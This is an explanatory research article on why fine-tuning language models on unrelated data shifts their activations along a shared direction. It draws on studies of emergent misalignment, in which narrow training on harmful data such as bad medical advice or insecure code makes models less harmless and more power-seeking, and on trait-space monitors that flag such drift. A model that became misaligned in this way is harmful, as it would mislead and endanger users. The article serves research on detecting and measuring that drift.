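# Why unrelated fine-tuning jobs move language models along the same shared activation direction

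## How a fine-tune's activation shift is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how the model works, and therefore its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes for each text. Several studies find that activations change even on text unrelated to the training data, and that fine-tuning on quite different subjects shifts them in largely the same direction. The size of this shared shift varies with the model, the layer and the measure, so researchers need to test whether it exists in each case.

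To measure how fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, researchers can train one copy of the model on arithmetic word problems and another on medical advice. They then give the original and both copies the same neutral sentence, such as "If you could travel anywhere in the world, where would you go?", and record the activations at the same place in each model. Subtracting the original's activations from each copy's gives two vectors, one for arithmetic and one for medicine. The question is whether these vectors point the same way and, if so, why.

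Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, ran this comparison on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on deliberately bad medical advice, among other data, and took readings on 115 neutral prompts. (The advice was bad because the team studies emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data.)

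### The residual stream and the weight update

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this vector as the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding e, a vector the model looks up for that token. Every layer then reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. After layer ℓ the stream holds

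h_ℓ = e + f_1 + f_2 + … + f_ℓ

where f_k is what layer k added. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. A change that training makes in layer 5 can therefore show up in a reading at layer 14, which is where Nghiem and colleagues took theirs in LLaMA 3.1 8B. The vector has 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates in their four models.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. If Φ₀ stands for all the starting weights, training moves them to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that many of the studies in this field use. LoRA freezes each starting weight matrix W₀ and trains a small addition to it, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. For an input x, the output of the matrix becomes

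h = W₀x + ΔWx, with ΔW = BA

The rank r, the number of columns in B, determines how many numbers are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank of 16 means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B begins at zero, so the copy and the starting model compute identical activations before the first training step.

### The activation shift and the mean shift

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study of how models change under narrow training, defines the basic quantity as a plain subtraction. For fine-tune i and input x,

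δ_i(x) = h_i(x) − h_0(x)

where h_i is the fine-tuned model's residual stream and h_0 the starting model's, at the same layer and on the same token of the same text. This is the activation shift. Averaging it over N inputs gives the mean shift, one vector per fine-tune and layer:

δ_i = (1/N) · [δ_i(x_1) + … + δ_i(x_N)]

Nghiem and colleagues average each model's activations first and then subtract, which yields the same vector. Averaging preserves the part of the shift that is common to every text, while the parts that vary randomly from one text to the next tend to cancel. If those varying parts are independent, averaging over N prompts shrinks their contribution by a factor of the square root of N, which is almost eleven for 115 prompts.

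Teams use different inputs and token positions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* uses 10,000 samples from a pretraining corpus, keeps only the first five tokens of each, and computes a separate mean for each position at the middle layer. Nghiem and colleagues read the last token of the prompt. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) try both the last token and an average over all prompt tokens, and warn that the average can dilute the signal.

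The size of the shift also depends on the text used to measure it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares models before and after training to play a word-guessing game, and finds shifts roughly three to five times larger on prompts from the game than on neutral ones. Two mean shifts are comparable only if they are measured on the same texts, and neutral texts are the natural choice because they favour neither fine-tune.

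Two fine-tuned models' activations can be very similar even if their shifts are unrelated, because fine-tuning moves activations only a short way from where they began. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained copies of the small model Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and found that activations before and after training had a cosine similarity (a measure of shared direction, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.96. Suppose two fine-tunes each add a shift at right angles to the original activation, just long enough to lower that similarity to 0.96, and the two shifts have nothing in common. The two fine-tuned activations would still have a similarity of 0.96 squared, or about 0.92. Nearly all of that similarity comes from the starting model, and subtracting that model's activations removes it.

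### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Length drops out entirely. A fine-tune that barely moves the activations can have a cosine of 1 with one that moves them a long way, which is why careful studies report the size of a shift separately.

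A cosine means little without its null baseline, the value it takes when the vectors are unrelated. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation of this value, which is small in a space with many dimensions. If two random vectors in d dimensions are scaled to length 1 and the axes are rotated so that the first lies along one of them, the cosine is the other vector's first coordinate. That vector's squared coordinates add up to 1 and all axes are equivalent, so each squared coordinate averages 1/d and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√d. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution, which is symmetric about zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d.

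For d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.0156, and an average absolute value of about 0.012. A cosine of 0.2 between two mean shifts is therefore almost thirteen standard deviations from chance, even though a correlation of that size would look weak in most fields.

That baseline assumes vectors with no preferred direction, but a model's activations tend strongly to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measure it as the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen pairs of tokens. In one late layer of the language model XLNet, they found an average of 0.98, nearly all of it due to a single rogue dimension, a coordinate so large that it dominates the cosine.

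Subtracting the starting model's activation cancels any such offset that training doesn't change, but the shifts may still not spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. If they were confined to about 50 dimensions, two unrelated shifts would typically have a cosine of about 0.14, positive or negative. The figure of 0.012 is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the typical size of the cosine between unrelated shifts.

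### Shared and specific components

Suppose several fine-tunes of one starting model have mean shifts that partly agree. A simple way to describe this is to write each as a sum,

δ_i = c + s_i

where c, the shared component, is the same for all of them and s_i, the specific component, belongs to fine-tune i alone. Let the specific components have equal length |s| and stand at right angles to c and to one another. When two of the mean shifts are multiplied together, every term containing an s vanishes and only |c|² remains. Each shift has squared length |c|² + |s|², so

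cos(δ_1, δ_2) = |c|² / (|c|² + |s|²)

With |c| = 2 and |s| = 1, the formula gives a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8. The specific components, which contain everything particular to arithmetic or to medicine, have a cosine of zero, so the 0.8 doesn't show that the two models learned nearly the same thing. The formula can also be used to find the components' relative lengths from the cosine. At a cosine of 0.5 the two components are equally long, and at 0.2 the specific one is twice as long as the shared one.

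Nobody observes c directly, so the obvious estimate is the average of the mean shifts over n fine-tunes. Subtracting that average from each shift introduces an artefact. The remainders of any two fine-tunes have a cosine of −1/(n − 1), even when their true specific components are unrelated. With twelve fine-tunes the cosine is −0.09, which does little harm, but with two it is −1 because the remainders are exact opposites whatever the models learned.

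The estimate also depends on which fine-tunes are in the collection. If every training set consists of harmful advice, c will include whatever effect harmful advice has on the activations. Because c is defined relative to the collection, it is more informative when the fine-tunes are more varied.

### Principal components and subspace overlap

Cosines compare vectors two at a time, while principal component analysis describes a whole collection. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most (the first principal component, or PC1), then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Researchers usually report PC1's share of the total variance, and a large share suggests that the vectors mostly lie along one line.

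PC1's share of the variance also needs a null baseline, which is well above zero. Nghiem and colleagues had twelve mean shifts per model, from four datasets with three random seeds each. They replaced each shift with a random direction of the same length, and repeated this 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of PC1's share in these random collections was between 13% and 24%, depending on the model. Even that is somewhat lenient as a test of agreement between datasets, because it treats the three seeds of one dataset as independent. If the shifts were identical across seeds but orthogonal across datasets, and all had the same length, PC1 would still account for a third of the variance.

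PCA can also mislead because it normally begins by subtracting the average of the vectors. When the vectors are the mean shifts of different fine-tunes, this step removes the estimate of c, so PC1 recovers the shared direction only if the fine-tunes have moved different distances along it. Chopra subtracts the average from a single fine-tune's shifts across many tokens, so his components describe how the shift varies from token to token and omit the part common to all tokens.

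Subspace overlap answers a looser question, whether two changes use the same set of directions. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, applies it to weight updates. He takes the 16 strongest output directions of each of two updates as the columns of matrices U_A and U_B, and computes

overlap = ‖U_Aᵀ U_B‖² / 16

which adds up the squared cosines between all pairs of directions, one from each set, and divides by 16. The result is 1 if the two sets span the same space and 16/m on average for random sets in m dimensions, or 0.004 when m is 4,096.

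Unlike a cosine, the overlap has no sign, so an update overlaps completely with its exact reverse. Altaf trained a model to prefer the better of two answers, and trained a control on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half. The real run's overlap with the control was 0.27, practically the same as its overlap with a second real run, 0.28. The signed cosine between the updates was 0.040 for the control and 0.084 for the second real run. Two fine-tunes can therefore "use the same subspace" while pushing in opposite directions inside it.

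### Agreement across inputs and agreement across fine-tunes

Putting the single-input shift back into the decomposition gives

δ_i(x) = c + s_i + r_i(x)

where r_i(x) is whatever fine-tune i does to input x beyond its average effect. The phrase "the same direction" can refer to either of two facts about this sum.

A shared direction may mean that one fine-tune shifts all its inputs alike, so that the input-dependent part r_i(x) is small beside c + s_i. Zhang and colleagues test for this by computing the cosine between a fine-tune's mean shift on its training prompts and its shift on each unrelated evaluation prompt. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports that, for a fine-tuned checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B, the mean shift on multiple-choice questions has a cosine of about 0.7 with the mean shift on other generic prompts. That is an angle of about 45 degrees, so each shift has about as large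 a component perpendicular to the other as along it. Adding the multiple-choice shift to the starting model's activations raised the rate at which it gave way to misleading cues from 0.18 to almost 0.9, whereas adding the generic shift raised it only to 0.28.

The phrase may also mean that separate fine-tunes shift activations in similar ways, so that s_i is small compared with c. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses such a result, in which models trained on different narrow datasets converged on nearly the same residual-stream direction. The paper cautions that all of these models were low-rank fine-tunes of a single released checkpoint, so the convergence is among updates to a common starting point.

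Agreement across inputs does not imply agreement across fine-tunes, or the reverse. A fine-tune could shift activations by the same vector on every text, even if no other fine-tune shares that vector. Two fine-tunes could also shift activations in nearly the same direction as each other on each text, while that direction varies from text to text. We therefore need to explain both how one set of changed weights acts on any text and what separate training runs have in common.

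## Evidence that unrelated fine-tunes shift activations the same way

Nghiem and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of mean activation shifts across training sets. In two of their four models, training on school mathematics and training on bad medical advice moved activations in nearly the same direction, at least within the small part of activation space they examined. There is less evidence from wholly benign fine-tunes, and it suggests much weaker agreement.

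For its main analysis, the team trained four instruction-tuned models separately on each of four datasets with three random seeds, producing 48 fine-tunes. The datasets were GSM8K, the bad medical advice, insecure code (programming answers with deliberate security holes), and a "jailbroken" set, which mixes ordinary requests with a few harmful ones and includes compliant answers to the harmful ones. Each run used a rank-16 LoRA, trained for two epochs on 1,000 examples.

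### Seven trait directions

Before comparing the full mean shifts, Nghiem and colleagues chose seven traits that matter for AI safety: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting human correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They averaged the starting model's activations over the 150 cases on each side, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction d_t for each trait t.

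The dot product δ · d_t measures how far a fine-tune's mean shift δ moves the model along trait t. Seven of these numbers, one per trait, replace the thousands of coordinates in δ. The team divided each number by the length of the starting model's average activation, because that length varies about 80-fold between models. This puts all 48 fine-tunes in the same seven-dimensional space.

The first principal component of the 48 profiles accounts for 78.6% of their variance. Its largest weights are on harmlessness (0.60) and helpfulness (0.52), with smaller positive weights on honesty and corrigibility and negative ones on power-seeking, confidence and sycophancy. Fine-tuning moved the models towards the negative end of this component, lowering their readings for harmlessness and helpfulness and raising those for power-seeking.

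Some of that 78.6% would appear by chance, because the seven trait directions overlap. The four desirable traits have positive cosines with one another and negative cosines with the other three. In Gemma 2 9B, the average size of these cosines is 0.42. If every cosine had that size, then on average (1 + 6 × 0.42)/7, or about half, of a random shift's squared length in trait space would lie along a single good-versus-bad axis. PC1's weights have the same signs as that axis.

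The team tested in two ways whether overlap between the trait directions inflated PC1's share. First, they projected random shifts of matching length onto the same traits. The 95th percentile of PC1's share in these random collections was 54.5%, 24 points below the observed share. Second, they transformed the profiles to remove the overlap. PC1's share then stayed between 67% and 98% within each model, but fell to 56.9% for all 48 fine-tunes together. The dominant axis is therefore real, but the overlap exaggerates its strength.

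### How stable the axis is

No single dataset creates the axis, since recomputing PC1 with any one dataset left out gave an axis with a cosine of at least 0.989 to the original. Leaving out bad medical advice changed the axis most. Adding three more datasets (risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations) gave a cosine of 0.992.

This check is weaker evidence about mathematics fine-tuning than it might seem, because PC1 would hardly change if the GSM8K shifts pointed in a different direction. Long vectors dominate a PCA, and most of the GSM8K shifts were short.

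The training method has little effect on the direction. The team repeated three of their fine-tunes, including one on sycophantic answers, with LoRA ranks of 4, 16 and 128. The resulting axes had cosines of 0.98 between ranks 4 and 16 and 0.94 between ranks 16 and 128. They also tried full fine-tuning on the three further datasets. For the two harmful ones, the shift had a cosine of at least 0.91 with the LoRA shift for the same data, with a median of 0.98. The low rank of LoRA therefore doesn't explain the direction. These comparisons hold the dataset fixed, so they can't show that different datasets shift activations in the same direction.

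### Direction and distance

The cosine between each fine-tune's activation shift and PC1 is more informative than PC1's share of variance. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, these cosines cluster around 0.98, whether or not the training data was harmful. The one exception is Gemma trained on the number sequences, at 0.88, but that run moved the activations by only 1.6% of their length, too little to determine a direction reliably.

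Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.98 with the same axis have a cosine of at least 0.92 with each other. So in these two models, GSM8K and bad medical advice produced trait profiles that point in almost the same direction, though the medical advice moved the model further. In Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, by contrast, the benign datasets produced smaller shifts that were less closely aligned with PC1.

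Longer training on benign data adds some support. The team trained all four models for 626 steps on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. The models' measured misalignment stayed low throughout, but they moved so far along PC1 that an alarm based on that distance alone would have flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The team's alarm for these long runs also takes the number of training steps into account. The distance along PC1 doesn't measure how much of the Alpaca shift lay in other directions.

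Six of the seven datasets in the direction comparison come from a small group of closely linked papers on emergent misalignment, and five of those six contain at least some harmful answers. This limits how unrelated the fine-tuning jobs are. The seventh dataset, GSM8K, is an imperfect control because Mistral exceeded the team's danger threshold at nine checkpoints while training on it.

Seven traits also cover only a small part of a space with several thousand dimensions. Suppose a fraction f of each shift's squared length lies in the subspace the traits span, and the remainders of two shifts are at right angles. If the two shifts have a cosine of 0.98 within that subspace, their cosine in the full space is only 0.98f, or about 0.1 when f is 0.1.

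### The same fine-tunes in the full activation space

Nghiem and colleagues also ran PCA on the full mean shifts, separately for each model because their dimensions differ. PC1's share dropped in every model, most steeply in Mistral.

| Model | PC1 share, seven traits | PC1 share, full space | Null baseline (95th percentile) | Three times the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 50.2% | 12.8% | 38% |
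| Mistral 7B | 94.4% | 36.9% | 12.8% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 91.9% | 55.4% | 21.7% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99.6% | 77.9% | 24.2% | 73% |

All four full-space figures exceed the team's null baseline by 24 to 54 percentage points. But that baseline is lenient because it treats the three seeds of each dataset as independent.

The last column allows a rough correction. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so PC1 of a random collection lies close to the longest vector, and PC1's share is roughly that vector's share of the total squared length. In Gemma, this implies that one run held about a quarter of that total. If the other two seeds of that dataset moved about as far in the same direction, the dataset alone would give PC1 a share of about 73%, even if all the other datasets were at right angles to it.

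By this stricter standard only LLaMA is clearly above the baseline. Gemma is slightly above it, Mistral is level with it and Qwen is below it. The top five components account for at least 97% of the variance in every model, but this is also weak evidence, because twelve shifts from four datasets would span only four directions if the seeds agreed, whether or not the datasets were related.

### What subtracting the average does

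Subtracting the average shift before PCA can hide a shared direction or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose three fine-tunes have mean shifts (10, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1). They share a direction, since their pairwise cosines are all at least 0.98. Subtracting the average leaves (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PC1 explains 100% of the variance but is perpendicular to the shared direction. PC1 also explains 100% of the variance for two opposite shifts, (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

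Nghiem and colleagues don't say whether they subtracted the average vector before computing PC1, either in the paper or its appendices. LLaMA's results suggest that they did. Without that step, PC1's share of the variance is at least the average squared cosine between the vectors and any fixed axis, with longer vectors counting for more. LLaMA's cosines with the pooled axis cluster around 0.98, which implies a share of about 96%, but the paper reports 84.6%.

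If so, their PC1 describes how the fine-tunes differ from one another. In LLaMA and Gemma, PC1 still matches the shared direction because the fine-tunes moved very different distances along it. The separate cosines confirm this for the trait profiles, but the team published no such cosines for the full activation space. A low PC1 share of variance in that space isn't evidence against a shared component, because the subtraction could have removed a large one from Mistral's fine-tunes.

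### Gemma 3 1B, layer by layer

The same issue is more serious in Chopra's study, where he explicitly subtracts the average. He fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools in a fixed format. For each task, he recorded the activation shift on every token of held-out examples from that task, then ran PCA on the shifts.

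At layer 7 of 26, the leading component accounted for 68% of the variance for GSM8K, 75% for tool calling, 79% for MultiNLI and 89% for refusals. At layer 22, it accounted for 17%, 18%, 33% and 20%, respectively. The variation therefore lies mostly along one direction early in the model and spreads over many directions later.

To interpret these directions, Chopra used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has an automatically written description of the text that activates it. A language model sorted these descriptions into seven categories. One category, "collateral", is for content unrelated to an assistant's work, such as trivia about particular places.

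At layer 22, collateral features were the largest group among the features strongly aligned with the leading directions. For GSM8K, they made up seven of the ten, and only one of the ten concerned reasoning. At layer 7, collateral features only tied with formatting features for MultiNLI and tool calling, and came second to reasoning features for refusals. The sorting model also used this category by default for any feature it couldn't connect to an assistant's abilities, which probably inflates the count.

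Fine-tuning on a task evidently changes activations along directions that have little to do with the task. A direction shared across tasks could explain this. At layer 7, the aligned features for MultiNLI and tool calling have identical category counts, which hints at a shared direction, but different features can produce the same counts. Cosines between the components of different tasks would show whether they share a direction, but Chopra doesn't report them.

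Even those cosines would not measure the mean shift, because subtracting the average over tokens removes both c and s_i. The leading component could account for 89% of the variance whether the mean shift was large, small or zero. The averages he subtracted would be more relevant, but he measured each on a different task's text, so a fair comparison would require measuring them all on the same neutral texts.

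### Different tasks in image-text models

*Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) found low average agreement between tasks in a different kind of model, one that encodes images and written descriptions into a common space. Park and Cho took six such models and fine-tuned each one's image encoder separately on eight classification tasks, including satellite photographs, textures, car models, road signs and handwritten digits.

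Researchers measured how much each fine-tune changed the cosine similarity between every image in one set and every text prompt in another. This produced a table of changes with the same shape for every model, so they flattened the tables into vectors and compared those. The vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.473 for different models trained on the same task, compared with 0.227 for the same model trained on different tasks.

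Cosines are higher between tasks with similar subject matter. The highest, 0.573, is between two satellite-image tasks, and those among three tasks that involve digits or similar symbols range from 0.320 to 0.442. Car models and scene recognition have a cosine of −0.149. Leaving out the four related pairs lowers the average only from 0.227 to about 0.19, so most of the tasks may still have something in common. If these values were cosines of mean shifts, an average of 0.227 would make the task-specific component nearly twice as long as the shared one.

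Park and Cho's tables record changes in image-prompt similarity, so they don't capture any movement of the image encodings that leaves those similarities unchanged. Park and Cho also compare the changes entry by entry, without first averaging over images. Their cosines therefore include all the variation in the shift from image to image, which could lower them considerably. The study shows that fine-tunes of one model don't have to agree strongly, but its figure can't be applied to the mean shifts of language models.

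### Benign fine-tunes of language models

The most direct test would compare many benign fine-tunes of the same starting model on unrelated subjects. It would measure each fine-tune's mean activation shift on the same neutral texts, then compute the cosine similarity between every pair of shifts. No such test appears to have been published.

Most related studies do not test whether unrelated fine-tunes shift activations the same way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares insecure code with toxic text and finds strongly similar activation-difference components, but both datasets are harmful. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless data in several languages. Two principal components account for 65% to 78% of the variance in that study, so the changes occupy few dimensions, but they do not all point the same way. The English-tuned models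 are consistently separate from the others, and the Irish-tuned models follow a distinct path.

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Delta Activations*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on law, mathematics, medicine, commonsense reasoning and coding, using three separate sets of 3,000 examples per subject, which produced 15 fine-tuned models from each pretrained model. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the activation shift at the last token across five generic prompts, such as an instruction template containing no task, and used these averages to sort the models by subject.

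The sorting worked well. The team measured it with the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance a to others in its own group with its average distance b to the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The mean shifts scored 0.61 on average, where 1 is perfect separation and around 0 is none. So the specific component is easy to detect, even on text unrelated to the training data.

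This doesn't rule out a large shared component. The ordinary distance between two mean shifts depends only on their difference, (c + s_1) − (c + s_2) = s_1 − s_2, so the shared component c cancels. If the team measured distance as 1 minus the cosine, a score of 0.61 would still fit cosines of 0.90 within a subject and 0.74 between subjects.

Another of their experiments is more revealing. Xu and colleagues trained models on two subjects mixed together and compared the mixed model's shift m with the two single-subject shifts, d₁ and d₂, and with their sum. For mathematics and commonsense reasoning the similarities were 0.58, 0.48 and 0.65. Taking these as cosines, they are related by

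cos(m, d₁ + d₂) = (|d₁| cos(m, d₁) + |d₂| cos(m, d₂)) / |d₁ + d₂|

If d₁ and d₂ have equal length and cosine ρ, this becomes 0.65 = (0.58 + 0.48) / √(2 + 2ρ), which gives ρ ≈ 0.33. The same calculation gives about −0.12 for mathematics and coding and −0.02 for commonsense reasoning and coding. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and they change if the two shifts differ in length, but none of the three cosines exceeds about 0.4 at any ratio of lengths.

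For comparison, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained models on the same task using either LoRA or a constant vector added at each layer. The LoRA's mean activation shift had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the constant vectors. A LoRA with random weights reached only 0.06, so random weight changes alone don't push activations in the trained direction.

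The estimates from *Delta Activations* are far below the 0.92 or more that the trait profiles imply for LLaMA and Gemma. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Xu and colleagues started from pretrained models, used only benign data, and compared all coordinates of the final layer. Nghiem and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, used mostly harmful data, and compared seven traits in a middle layer. Each starting model in *Delta Activations* has 90 pairs of fine-tunes on different subjects, whose cosines could be computed directly. Doing this, and repeating the experiment with the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, would show how much of the gap comes from the starting point.

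## How one weight update shifts every input by almost the same vector

Fine-tuning on arithmetic can change a model's activations on a sentence about travel because the changed weights apply to every text. The change also tends to point the same way from one text to the next because the model's activations are anisotropic, as a calculation for a single layer shows.

### The gradient of one layer

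Take one weight matrix W, which turns an incoming activation h into an output Wh. During training, each token t has an incoming activation h_t and an error signal g_t, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The error signal points the way the output would have to move to raise the loss fastest, so training moves the output in the opposite direction. The gradient for the whole matrix is a sum of outer products, each error multiplied by its transposed input, as *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) sets out. Leaving aside a constant factor for averaging, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

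ΔW = −η Σ g_t h_tᵀ

Now give the model a new text, whose activation at this layer is x. The output shifts by

ΔW x = −η Σ g_t (h_t · x)

The new text enters this formula only through the dot products h_t · x. The shift is therefore a weighted sum of the same error signals for any text, and each weight measures how similar x is to one training activation.

If activations had no preferred direction, h_t · x would be close to zero for unrelated text, and the step would hardly affect it. Suppose instead that every activation is a large common mean μ plus a small remainder, so that h_t = μ + z_t and x = μ + z. If the remainders are perpendicular to μ, then h_t · x = |μ|² + z_t · z, and the shift becomes

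ΔW x = −η|μ|² Σ g_t − η Σ g_t (z_t · z)

The first term doesn't contain z, so it is the same vector for every text.

### A worked example

Suppose |μ|² = 9 and each remainder has a squared length of 1. Two activations with unrelated remainders then have a cosine of 9/10, close to the average of 0.885 that Timkey and van Schijndel measured between random tokens in the last layer of GPT-2. Every weight h_t · x then lies between 8 and 10, and is about 9 for an unrelated text.

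Suppose the training data has two tokens, with error signals (1, 0) and (0, 1) and perpendicular remainders. The update shifts an unrelated text by −η(9, 9). It shifts the first training input by −η(10, 9), where the first component is larger because that input's remainder overlaps with itself. The two shifts have a cosine of 0.999, so the update affects trained and unseen text almost identically. Without the common mean, the training input would shift by −η(1, 0) and the unrelated text wouldn't shift.

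Besides a large mean, the constant shift requires error signals that don't add up to zero. If the second error signal were (−1, 0), it would cancel the first in the sum. The unrelated text would then stay where it was, while the two training inputs would shift in opposite directions.

Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, give an exact version of this split, which they use to train models with very coarse 4-bit numbers. For N tokens with average error signal ḡ, and with μ as the average activation of those tokens,

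Σ g_t h_tᵀ = N ḡ μᵀ + Σ (g_t − ḡ) z_tᵀ

The cross terms vanish because deviations from an average add up to zero. The last sum is N times the covariance between error signals and activations, and it contains every change that training makes for some inputs but not others.

The constant part acts like an update to a bias, the trainable vector that some layers add to their output. The gradient for a bias is Σ g_t, so a matrix whose inputs have a large mean behaves as if it had one. In the example, this implicit bias changes nine times as fast as a real one would.

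A comparison in *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) suggests that the mean activation can dominate the gradient in practice. Shifting a model's activations to remove their mean made its early gradients nearly orthogonal to those of the unshifted model, both in a one-layer calculation and in full models. We would expect this if the mean accounted for most of the original gradient. But the result applies to the start of training, when a constant correction can reduce the error most, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model.

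### Why activations share a large mean

Researchers first noticed the common mean in word embeddings. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) traces the observation to Mu and Viswanath, who found in 2018 that embeddings share a mean direction and a few dominant components, and that these encode how often a word appears rather than what it means. In 2019, Gao and colleagues described a similar "representation degeneration" in text-generating models. The same year, Ethayarajh found anisotropy throughout the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2.

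The early explanations combined the training loss with the uneven frequency of words. At each position, the loss raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. Rare tokens are almost never the correct ones, so training repeatedly pushes their embeddings away from the model's current activation, in much the same direction.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) reports anisotropy in language models that build words from characters, which shouldn't suffer directly from rare tokens, and in image and audio models. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds it even in untrained transformer layers. That paper links anisotropy to self-attention, which lets each token draw information from others, and finds that it appears when training pushes attention to concentrate sharply on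 a few tokens.

More recent work treats these causes as complementary. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked embeddings during the training of several model families. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, frequent tokens stayed closer to their average position than rare ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log-frequency and distance. The pattern was much weaker in EuroBERT, whose developers balanced the languages in its training data. Bernas and colleagues also found that unusually large gradients fall along directions already dominant in the activations, so training tends to reinforce an existing bias.

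Cao and colleagues saw such reinforcement while training Qwen3-0.6B on 100 billion tokens. They divided the length of the mean activation by the typical length of an activation, a ratio that would be 0.95 in the worked example. This ratio generally rose during training, most clearly in early and middle layers. In a late layer, the mean had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the activations' strongest direction. Both the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer amplified the mean early in training, but later most of the amplification came from the feed-forward part.

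The size of the mean varies widely between models, though. Among six large current models, *Kronecker Embeddings* finds that GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings are about 60 times as anisotropic as those of the next most anisotropic model. Timkey and van Schijndel found an average cosine as low as 0.40 among the later layers they measured, in one layer of BERT. At a cosine of 0.5, |μ|² is no larger than the squared length of the remainder, and a training input gets twice the weight of an unrelated one. A constant shift should therefore be stronger in some models and layers than in others.

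### Where the derivation weakens

The calculation covers one step of plain gradient descent in one linear layer. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps in a deep, nonlinear network, usually with a different optimiser.

Normalisation rescales the residual stream before each layer of a transformer. This changes the size and direction of the mean across tokens, μ, but doesn't remove it, so μ has to be measured at the input of the weight matrix. Rescaling also means that the same added vector has less effect on a token whose activation has a very large norm.

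Over many training steps, each update adds its own constant shift, and the sum stays constant across inputs as long as the mean activation μ changes little. Once these shifts have corrected all the error that a constant can correct, the error signals begin to cancel, and further training works mainly on differences between inputs. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of the loss. For a simplified model, *Rethinking Activation Functions* derives a curvature equal to the covariance of the activations plus the outer product of their mean with itself. In the worked example, this makes learning along the mean at least nine times as fast as in any other direction. Constant shifts should therefore appear early in a fine-tune and make up a smaller share of the total change in a long one.

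In LoRA, the matrix B is zero at the start of training, so only B receives a gradient. After one step, the weight h_t · x becomes (Ah_t) · (Ax), the dot product of the two activations after A compresses each to r numbers. A random A roughly preserves such products. With suitable scaling and a rank of 16, the 9 in the example stays near 9, varying by about 1 between texts, apart from an overall factor common to all texts, so the constant shift remains.

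Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, this leaves only the sign of each entry. If the gradient is purely the constant part, ḡμᵀ, the sign of each entry is the sign of an entry of ḡ times the sign of an entry of μ. Every text near μ therefore still shifts in one direction, but that direction is now sign(ḡ) instead of ḡ. For ḡ = (10, 1), Adam moves the output along (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.77 with ḡ.

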